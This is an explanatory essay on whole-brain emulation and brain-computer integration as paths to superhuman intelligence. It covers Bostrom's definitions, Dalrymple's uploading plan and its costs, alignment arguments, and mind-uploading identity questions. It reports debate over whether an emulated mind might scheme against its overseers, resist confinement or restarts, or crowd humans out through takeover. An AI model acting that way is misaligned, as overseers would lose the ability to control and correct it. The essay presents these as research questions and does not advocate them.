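# Whole-Brain Emulation and Neural Integration as Routes to Superhuman Intelligence

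## Three routes to superhuman intelligence

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. Most work towards it builds artificial intelligence from scratch, which researchers call de novo AI. Two other routes start from the human brain. Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Neural integration would join living brains to computers, or to other brains, so closely that they work as one thinking system. Researchers disagree about whether either brain route could succeed before de novo AI does, and about whether anyone should try.

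### What counts as superhuman

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from dealing with other people and judging wisely to doing original science. A program that only plays chess therefore does not qualify. The definition allows for any material, such as a digital computer or cultured brain tissue, and does not require conscious experience. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".

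Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps nearly the same definition but softens that exclusion. According to *SRG 4*, one of Katja Grace's chapter summaries for an online reading group, the book allows that a large, well-connected network of people might become superintelligent. Another summary, *Superintelligence 5*, covers the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

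Speeding up one mind has different effects from adding more minds. In Grace's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person thinking at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Collective intelligence helps when a task can be split into parts. Bostrom thought that a system with any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most at the start.

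The idea of machines building better machines predates Bostrom's work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

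### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. If input from other neurons pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long that travels along the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron either more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have far more influence than others. A brain learns and remembers through lasting changes in its neurons and synapses, which neuroscientists call plasticity.

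The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Bostrom's 1998 paper used a round figure of 100 billion, with about 5,000 synapses each, for a total of 500 trillion connections. Laboratory animals have far fewer neurons. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives 302 for the worm *C. elegans*, roughly 100,000 for a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva, and about 70 million for a mouse, which is less than a thousandth of the human count. Neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence, though, since elephants have an estimated 257 billion (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

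### From new AI to copied brains

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three pathways to human-level AI, which differ in how much they take from biology: AI built from the ground up, AI based loosely on the principles of the brain, and whole-brain emulation.

De novo AI takes the least from the brain. Examples include today's large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. As Schons describes the process, a model starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The model predicts the next word of a text. A learning algorithm then compares the prediction with the real word and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Engineers repeat this across text from much of the internet. They call the result a neural network, but it has very little in common with brain tissue. These models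 already do better than people on many cognitive tasks.

In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach from first principles because it would require programmers to understand what they were building. Programmers can train a system on vast amounts of text without that understanding.

Whole-brain emulation takes the most from biology. In Bostrom's outline in the same article, technicians freeze or vitrify a brain (turn it to a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software traces the neurons through the images and maps their connections in three dimensions. Programmers combine the map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the resulting model on a powerful computer. Bostrom thought this would need very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

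That last claim rests on a hypothesis from the field's founding document. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need only a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Software engineers already work this way when they make a new computer imitate an old one. They reproduce how the old processor handles its stored data, and the old programs run even if nobody knows how those programs work. If the hypothesis fails, emulation loses much of its appeal as an engineering project and has to wait for a theory of the brain.

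A perfect copy of an ordinary person would only be as clever as that person. To reach superhuman intelligence, the copy's owners could run it faster, make thousands of copies, or edit it. Bostrom's case for digital minds in general relies on hardware, whose components are about ten million times faster than neurons. However, fast components do not guarantee a fast mind. Schons reports that when researchers tested a basic human-scale brain model on about 14,000 graphics processors, it ran 120 times slower than real time because the links between the processors slowed it down.

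Neuromorphic AI, which uses principles or algorithms from the brain without copying any one person, lies between these two routes. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for computer chips with brain-like circuits.) Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, describes a spectrum from completely unnatural techniques, through designs increasingly close to the brain, to emulation. AI has already borrowed some ideas from the brain. Learning from reward and processing sights and sounds in layers both have counterparts there.

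The middle of the spectrum matters because emulation projects would pass through it. Long before anyone can copy a whole mind, researchers will have partial brain emulations, which are working models of some of the brain's parts or mechanisms. An AI developer could use the helpful algorithms from those and ignore the rest. In The Conversation, Bostrom judged that emulation efforts would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude and distorted human-like mind.

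### Emulation and simulation

The argument for copying brains depends on the difference between "emulation" and "simulation", terms that people use loosely. A simulation matches a system's outputs, whether or not it reproduces their inner causes, while an emulation matches them by reproducing those causes at some chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns statistical patterns in the text and can write new entries in the writer's style and with the writer's opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. More text would improve the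 imitation but would not make it an emulation.

The example assumes that the emulation is detailed enough to contain the memory. If brains store memories partly in a feature the modellers left out, the emulation would get the question wrong too.

Sandberg and Bostrom define the distinction between simulation and emulation mathematically. A system has state x(t) at time t. With input I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. The model simulates the system if, from a matching initial state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition rules out a model that gets the right outputs only through a clever choice of G.

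No brain model could pass even the test for simulation if the test were applied strictly. A circuit of just three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done, and noise could make even the original act differently on a second try.

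"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" distinguishes three grades of success. A brain emulation models the workings of a brain, a mind emulation does so well enough to produce a mind, and a person emulation reproduces one particular mind. A mind emulation would be enough if the goal were superhuman intelligence alone. Anyone who wants the copy because they trust the person needs a person emulation, which is harder to achieve.

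No one knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, it may also need to model glial cells, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimum standard, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". It requires, among other things, a complete and verified wiring map, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators. A model that meets this standard counts as an emulation but may still be inaccurate, because accuracy is measured separately. They call an emulation "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons.

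### The three tasks of emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. Recording has to come first because it needs a living animal, and mapping destroys the brain. Researchers record neurons firing while the animal perceives and acts, and sometimes switch chosen neurons on or off to see what changes. Mapping produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain or region and the synapses that connect them. The model combines both kinds of data, and researchers give it a simulated or robotic body so they can compare its behaviour with the animal's.

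Bostrom's 2014 book also names three steps, though different ones. As *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* sets them out, they are scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and having enough hardware to run it. This scheme omits recording from the living brain and assumes that the model needs only a map of dead tissue and general knowledge of how each type of neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues regard inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, and they use recordings both to set the model's parameters and to check its predictions. The difference matters for the human brain because they see severe physical obstacles to recording every neuron in any mammal. Researchers would have to learn the rules linking structure to function in small animals and hope that they carry over.

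### Joining brains to machines

Neural integration adds to a living brain through a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Doctors already use similar implants. Deep brain stimulation sends pulses into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, and other devices decode brain activity so that people who cannot speak or move can communicate. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) defends AI-assisted interfaces on these medical grounds, arguing that withholding a workable device from locked-in patients is not a neutral choice.

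An interface of that sort restores an ability that most people have. Integration that produced superhuman intelligence would have to go well beyond this, with brain and machine sharing the thinking and together outperforming any unaided human. Bostrom doubted that implants would get there. Surgery carries risks that healthy people have little reason to accept, and eyes and fingers already give decent access to external computers. More data would not help much if the brain could not think any faster. Making it think faster would require engineers to upgrade nearly the whole brain, and in a passage quoted beneath *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* he pointed out that this amounts to building a human-level AI, which would not need to be inside a skull. He was no more hopeful about sending thoughts directly from one brain to another, since each brain represents concepts in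 its own way and there is no common format.

### Where the ideas came from

Proposals to merge people with machines predate the brain implants that might do it. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote of a "man-computer symbiosis" in which brains and computers would be tightly coupled, though he was thinking more of screens and keyboards than of surgical implants. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed intimate links between humans and computers among the ways superhuman intelligence might arise.

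Emulation, long a staple of science fiction under the name "uploading", got its first detailed technical plan from a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to work out what the project would take. They set aside ethics, personal identity and social consequences. The workshop led to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which they presented as a first draft. They followed the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that a design for an untested technology should list its own uncertainties and the experiments that would reduce them. The field has stayed small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

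In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom presented it as an advantage of emulation that its goal was well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far artificial intelligence was from success. AI then advanced much faster than emulation, even without a clear measure of progress. Bostrom's 2009 essay was more accurate. He thought approaches that imitate biology were more certain to succeed eventually, but warned that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well succeed sooner. By 2014 his list of paths to superintelligence had grown to five: AI, emulation, brain-computer interfaces, improvements to human biology (for instance through genetic selection), and improvements to networks and organisations. He took this variety as a reason to think that at least one path would succeed.

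There are four views on what to do with the brain routes. Some people would emulate first, hoping that a copied human would be easier to align with human values than a new AI, or that many copies of trusted people could help during a dangerous period. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines both hopes. Others would integrate first because they think a hybrid of brain and machine would have the strengths of each and keep humans involved. A third group expects de novo AI to determine the outcome. The same memo supports this view, judging that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. The fourth view is that emulation research is dangerous and best avoided. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the harm would come from the research along the way, although it grants that a finished emulation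 would be mostly aligned with human values.

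## The case for emulating human brains first

People who would emulate brains first are mostly worried about alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to act on human values. Nobody has shown how to do this for an AI built from scratch that is much cleverer than its makers. A copied person would already have human values, so engineers would not have to write them down or train them into a machine. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

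### From a faithful copy to a superhuman one

What a person cares about, and how they reason about it, depends on how their brain works. An emulation reproduces the inner causes of behaviour, so an accurate one would keep a promise or refuse an order for the same reasons as the original person. This argument assumes that the scan captures whatever human values depend on, and that the volunteer had good values.

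An AI trained to imitate a trustworthy person offers less assurance of safety than an emulation of that person, even if it learns from brains instead of text. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue about a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), discusses the shortcut of training a large AI model to predict recordings of neural activity. One participant, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the result might be powerful without being aligned. The model could match the recordings while working quite differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in a new situation. A model built from the brain's physical structure avoids some of that risk, because researchers can work out what the structure will do without extrapolating from past behaviour.

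Supporters also argue that copying a human brain takes better tools but no new theory of intelligence, a hypothesis set out in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. It would not require a theory of human values either, which adds to its appeal. Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to upload people, takes the idea furthest. In *Upload the Human*, a March 2026 preview of its homepage, the company claims 70 per cent accuracy in predicting how neurons fire from anatomy alone, and calls the remaining gap "a data problem, not a science problem".

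That is true only if the builders can tell which details to keep. A reader of the dialogue objected that, without a theory, nobody knows in advance whether treating two types of receptor as one would change a train of thought. The reader cited the worm *C. elegans*, in which some learning happens in protein circuits inside individual neurons rather than in the connections between them, and would therefore finish emulating the worm before attempting anything larger. Supporters can reply that experiments will reveal which details matter. They may be right, but the project would then need a long research programme as well as better microscopes.

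Once the copy runs, its owners can duplicate it, speed it up and cautiously modify it. Duplicating it and speeding it up don't change the mind, so they preserve whatever trust the original person had earned. Both assume enough affordable computing power, and they produce only the collective and speed forms of superintelligence. Creating a mind that can do work no human can do at all requires modifying the emulation, for instance by adding neurons. This assumes that the changes make the person more intelligent without making them worse. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true emulation could raise its own intelligence and "somehow" prevent an AI catastrophe.

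### What the copies would be for

Supporters disagree about how much emulation they need. The more modest plan is to copy people who already work on alignment and run the copies faster. The organiser presents this in the dialogue's introduction as a third option, alongside slowing AI down and making human researchers more productive. OpenAI had a comparable plan at the time, called Superalignment, to build an automated alignment scientist. An uploaded scientist would do the same job, but might offer a better guarantee of good intentions than a language model.

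According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares believe that humanity, at its current level of ability, should not attempt to align powerful AI. They would first enhance human intelligence, possibly by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. They favor enhancement in general, which would include biological methods if those worked sooner. Their approach also depends on governments halting the development of powerful AI long enough for this to happen.

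Whether speed is enough depends on why alignment is hard. Two readers of the dialogue disagreed about what would happen if today's alignment researchers had a hundred years to work. One thought they could solve the problem, if it has a solution. The other expected them to settle on a plausible but wrong answer and kill everyone by relying on it. Fast copies of these researchers would help a great deal if they mainly lack time. If they lack ability, someone would have to enhance the copies, which is the step with the weakest guarantee.

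*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broadest claim, that biological superintelligences would entirely avoid both the alignment problem and the problem of controlling a superhuman machine if they arrived before human-level AI. The post applies the term to any superhuman intelligence whose functional organisation closely resembles that of a human brain, whether or not it is made of living tissue. The four kinds are detailed emulations, people with brain implants, coarse brain-like software (including neuromorphic AI), and living brains enlarged or improved by bioengineering.

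The argument from human values supports emulating a well-chosen person, but gives little support to neuromorphic AI. A detailed copy of a particular person inherits that person's values, and someone with an implant presumably keeps most of theirs. Coarse brain-like software inherits only general features of brains, such as ways of learning, which are compatible with almost any values, including a murderer's.

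Researchers might also study emulations as working examples of human values and use what they learned to align de novo AI. This would take far fewer copies than a workforce of uploaded scientists. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts that it would add much. Language models trained on human writing already contain detailed information about human morality, and researchers can interview living people instead of scanning their brains, which would kill them. One person's values may also be unrepresentative, so the study might need many scans.

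According to the Foresight workshop, emulating human brains first works as a strategy only if human-level AI does not arrive very soon, a concerted effort can speed emulation up a lot, and the extra speed does not create new dangers. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who worked on the 2025 emulation report, recalls taking up the subject mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, hoping that models shaped directly by human brains would share human values. The speed of AI development has since made Schons "less certain" about the strategy, and the article now emphasises the benefits for science and medicine.

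### Dalrymple's plan

Dalrymple (2023), who had earlier led a project on the worm's nervous system, gave the emulation-first camp a concrete engineering proposal in a Foresight workshop talk, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*. He said the plan might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

The case relies on an argument Dalrymple made in the dialogue about which parts of the brain matter. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In so short a time, chemicals can diffuse only across the gap at a synapse, so all other signaling must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. Fast thinking therefore depends on what happens at membranes and synapses, so an emulation can leave out most of the cell's other machinery, such as gene-regulation networks.

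Dalrymple thought a scan would have to measure how densely each kind of protein is packed at each place in the membranes, as well as the membranes' shapes. These proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones and determine how each patch of membrane responds, and he expected at least dozens of importantly different kinds. He proposed expanding the tissue in a gel and labelling the proteins with combinations of fluorescent tags that work like barcodes. He thought it about 70 per cent likely that the proteins would prove an obstacle, and about 30 per cent likely that glial cells would.

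The plan would test the method on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells, before anyone scans a person. Researchers would record an organoid's neurons firing, slice and scan the same tissue, build a model from the scan, and check whether the model reproduced the recorded activity. Machine learning would find the rules that connect structure to activity. But an organoid has no behaviour, so matching its activity would not show that a model had preserved a memory or a skill. The organiser pointed out that an uploaded worm would allow a better test, because researchers could check whether it remembered where it had learned to find food.

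Asked for the cost, Dalrymple worked it out from a few numbers:

- The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding it 11 times in each dimension gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
- A light-sheet microscope, which images one thin illuminated layer at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. The whole job therefore takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
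- Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time takes roughly 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, the microscopes cost about $120 billion, not counting research and operations.

Mass production could lower the cost. If the price fell by a fifth each time the number of microscopes doubled, the last ones would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first. The project would be far cheaper still if the size of a synapse and the shape of a cell predicted which proteins were present. Researchers could then scan with X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, which is much faster but can distinguish very few tags. Dalrymple estimated that this would take 300 beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion. Researchers would still have to measure the proteins in samples from every brain area to test the prediction.

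The argument from reaction times is weakest on learning. It covers only thoughts that take a moment, whereas people learn over minutes, hours and days, partly through the slower chemistry that the argument leaves out. Dalrymple acknowledged this in the discussion below the dialogue, where he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He had earlier compared such an upload to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

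The organiser suspected that a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, uploaded at the door of the exam room, would still do well even if the copy could not learn. A sceptical reader replied that the medallist had done most of the hard learning in the months before the exam. A copy of a great physicist that could not build new knowledge on old would beat GPT-4, the AI of the day, at string theory, but it could not write groundbreaking papers. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, so a copy that cannot learn has less to offer now than it did in 2023.

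Dalrymple thought such copies might be useful if people can solve hard problems by splitting them into short, separate pieces, an idea known as factored cognition, but he was unsure whether this works. He did not expect the plan to save the world even if someone also solved learning, which was one reason he was not pursuing it. Dalrymple had therefore stopped advocating his plan, the best-developed one for uploading researchers, by the time people debated it.

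### Whether an emulated person would be safe

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses emulation to show that alignment is possible in principle. If someone scanned a person's brain and ran a faster copy, the copy would be more capable than the original but share its aims almost perfectly. The post concedes that the copy might still scheme against the original, for instance if the original forced it to work. Its good behaviour would depend partly on how people treated it. Overseers who wanted to be safe might confine the copy, watch its thoughts and restart it whenever it objected. Doing this to a conscious person would be a serious wrong and would give them a reason to resist.

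An emulation has to be accurate, and small errors could matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates the rules by which neurons respond from moment to moment from the rules by which they change over time. The momentary responses seem robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules of change look far more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules could be coherent and recognisable yet drift away from the original as if on a long-term drug, and that at worst the scan would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

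The drug evidence is limited because a living brain constrains how far a drug can push it. Most people who take antidepressants, or who have slept badly, keep their moral convictions, and society does not regard them as strangers with unknown aims. But faulty rules might put an emulation into states that no biological brain could enter, as the memo points out. Slow drift is also hard to catch, because an emulation could pass every test in its first week and still change later.

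Sandberg, who also took part in the dialogue, was more hopeful. People know roughly how human minds work and can recognise when one goes seriously wrong, so an emulation's failures should be easier to spot than an alien machine's. His main doubt was whether the result would be human or merely "humanish", similar in behaviour but different underneath. He expected experiments to settle this, because researchers could check whether the emulation's responses had causes resembling those in a biological brain. He also cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing. That principle is less reassuring now that language models successfully imitate human conversation without being built like people.

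A perfect copy would still be in a position no human has occupied. It might think faster than everyone it dealt with, exist in many versions, and know that other people could switch it off. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such circumstances. Large differences in power make the problem worse. In the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one participant observed that such differences have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger ones than ever before. Another worried that individual humans are themselves poorly aligned. Most people behave decently when others can stop them, but this is little evidence of how they would behave if nobody could.

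Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes where this could lead even if no one intends harm. It reviews *The Age of Em*, economist Robin Hanson's book about a society in which fast, copied uploads dominate the economy. In Hanson's account, some biological humans survive at the margins on investment income. The reviewer thinks even this is too optimistic, because uploads that clever ought to find a way to take that income too.

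The participant who raised the abuse of power wanted a plan now. The reply was that people would put enormous effort into planning once uploading looked practical, and that reasonable plans already exist. One is to upload many people with different values and enhance them slowly and together, so that none gets far ahead of the rest. This plan guards better against a single dominant mind than against Hanson's scenario, in which the uploads as a group leave everyone else behind. It also requires many more scans, and someone would have to stop the owners of the most promising upload from running a million copies of it.

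The strongest objection to the argument concerns self-modification. According to the memo, even a small chemical change can alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention, with effects that would be very hard to interpret. Values can also shift without any editing, as they do in ordinary people over a lifetime, and a fast emulation would live through many lifetimes. Even a kind person with enormous power, running for what felt like millions of years, could cause a catastrophe through one careless experiment. Defenders answer that a more intelligent mind would also be better at foreseeing and avoiding mistakes.

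The operators could reduce the risk somewhat by keeping a saved version, changing one thing at a time, and asking the unmodified person to judge each result. But after enough changes, the unmodified person would be judging a mind much cleverer than their own, which is the alignment problem again. Eon Systems advertises that a digital human is "aligned by definition". At most, that holds for an accurate copy of a good person in fairly normal conditions, before anyone enhances it.

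The memo argues that people can see far more of what happens inside language models than inside a brain, and that by the time emulations exist, developers will have spent much more effort on designing, aligning and testing AI. But an emulation is also software, so its operators could look for problems by recording every simulated neuron, pausing the run and repeating it with one thing changed. These recordings are useful only to people who can interpret them. The case for emulation first rests on building a working mind without a theory of how minds work, and a team without such a theory would have trouble interpreting the recordings. Researchers do not fully understand language models either, so neither side has a strong case on this point. An emulation's advantage is that it starts as a copy of a human mind, and this advantage shrinks as the mind changes.

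### Death, consciousness and identity

The scanning methods closest to practical use destroy the brain. A volunteer would have to die, at least biologically, before anyone knew whether the copy worked, and philosophers disagree on whether the person would survive in any sense. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether the upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person.

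Some theorists hold that only biological systems can be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and defends it with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would do so either suddenly or gradually. If suddenly, replacing one tiny part would take the person from full experience to none. Gradual loss would mean that someone with badly degraded experience sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout, so a complete upload would be conscious too. The argument applies only to a perfect functional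 copy, and only if a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do.

Identity is harder, because two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original, Dave, unharmed, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to regard BioDave as Dave, with the rights to Dave's possessions and friendships, and DigiDave as somebody else. If so, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave should turn DigiDave into Dave. One possible answer is that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, which would be DigiDave if BioDave were destroyed. On this view, though, one person's survival depends on whether someone else exists. Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic, but unsure enough that he says he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

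Neither question affects what an emulation could do. If it reproduces the original's behaviour, it can prove the same theorems and design the same experiments whether or not it feels anything, and a copy that is not really Dave still has Dave's skills. But the answers matter a great deal for how people should treat it. If emulations are conscious, anyone who runs thousands of them as a workforce, edits them and deletes the failures is doing those things to people. If they are not, replacing humanity with them would remove what makes life worth living, the risk that most worries the Scientific American reviewer.

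The answers also affect who volunteers. In the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, a sceptic predicted that anyone willing to undergo destructive scanning would be highly unusual and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others pointed to astronauts, to mountaineers who attempted peaks that had killed earlier climbers, and to people already close to death. The sceptic replied that an astronaut expects to come home, while this volunteer is certain to die physically and may not return, or may return with a damaged mind. Eon Systems' preview page proposes terminal patients among its first customers. Volunteers could not know in advance how good the copy would be. Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, says that scientists have no agreed standard for "good enough", and warns that people could give up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them.

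A project to emulate scientists would have even fewer candidates to choose from, because they would have to be outstanding at their work, trustworthy with great power, and willing to die for the attempt.

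## The case for joining human brains to machines

Neural integration, which many of its supporters call "the merge", would join a living brain to a machine, so no one would have to die first. Supporters want people to grow more intelligent along with AI by adding to their existing brains. They fear that people will otherwise have no say in a world of much smarter machines. They also expect a combined system to pursue human aims as long as a living brain stays in charge of it.

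### Musk, Altman, Kurzweil and the pessimists

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. Axios' *Elon Musk* records his early fear that AI might push people aside, just as humans, once they became much cleverer than other primates, pushed gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees into small corners of the world. He wanted a "symbiosis" with AI that would spread intelligence widely and prevent a monopoly. According to Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026), his reason for planning to make more implants in 2026 was still to keep pace with superintelligent AI.

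Musk explained how the human part could stay in charge in an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He divided a person into three layers. The limbic system, a group of older brain structures, supplies drives such as hunger and lust. The cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter but works mostly to satisfy those drives. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. Musk said a superintelligent AI could join this third layer, and humans would remain useful as its "source of will".

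Musk sees the obstacle as how slowly people express themselves. He estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. An AI trying to please people would be like someone trying to please a houseplant, which gives few clues about what it needs. Musk thought implants could raise human output a thousandfold, perhaps a millionfold, and so bring AI closer to what people collectively want. Teslarati quotes his earlier hope that a fast link "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". By 2024 he was more cautious, telling Fridman that it might help with AI safety but was no panacea.

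Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made his case for merging with machines in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". In the main passage, quoted in Truthdig's hostile article *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he says humanity can be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or it can work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Altman called merging probably the best case, but by his definition it could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig reasonably objects that making friends with a machine is not merging with it.

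Altman has since moved towards the literal meaning. His June 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity* predicts that some people will "plug in" once fast brain interfaces exist, while many others will live much as before. In January 2026 he and five co-founders launched Merge Labs, which develops brain interfaces and plans "in decades rather than years". It had $252 million from investors including OpenAI, according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment on practical grounds, saying that technology becomes more useful whenever people get a more direct way to express what they want. Co-founder Alex Blania went further in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. He thinks a device that helps people use AI to imagine and understand more is as important as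 human-level AI, because it makes AI meaningful to people.

Musk, too, has long used the bootloader image, as a warning. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he suggested humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still worried about AI safety. That would not require a human brain to be in charge, so it fits poorly with his case for implants.

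The inventor and Google researcher Ray Kurzweil is the most optimistic of the three. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to connect brains to computers with tiny particles. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement, according to Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). He thinks that using AI through a separate device slows people down, and that the point of being human is to expand what humans are. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger around 2045. If those dates are right, people would live alongside machines at least as clever as themselves for about sixteen years before the merger.

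Kurzweil and Blania would want humans to merge with machines even if AI were harmless. Some people who worry about AI safety want a merge because they expect AI to be dangerous. They reason that human-level AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that unenhanced people will lose control soon afterwards. Engineers might align such a system with human values for a while, but it would not stay aligned, because it would be much cleverer than its makers and would keep changing. Even if people did keep control, awful people would use the technology to do awful things on a larger scale. They conclude that humans must become superintelligent themselves, and wiser as well as cleverer, before they lose control. The original brain might then be to a larger mind what the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, is to a human one. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise doubts that people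 can keep their collective grasp on the world without fusing with machines faster.

### Five ways to join a brain to something else

These arguments treat "merging" as one thing, but it covers at least five mechanisms, which would raise intelligence in different ways.

**Joining a brain to a machine could give a person a faster link to an AI model.** The model would do the extra thinking, and the person would save the time it takes to put a request into words and type it. An early form already exists. *Neuralink Shows Control of the AI Agent Grok by Thought* (Gubailovsky) describes a trial participant who had lost the ability to speak and used an implant to call up Grok, an AI agent from Musk's xAI, and give it a task. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) predicts that by 2027 a headband will do something similar for healthy people. In one scene, the user looks at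 a chart for ten seconds and is confused by the labels, so the AI rewrites them.

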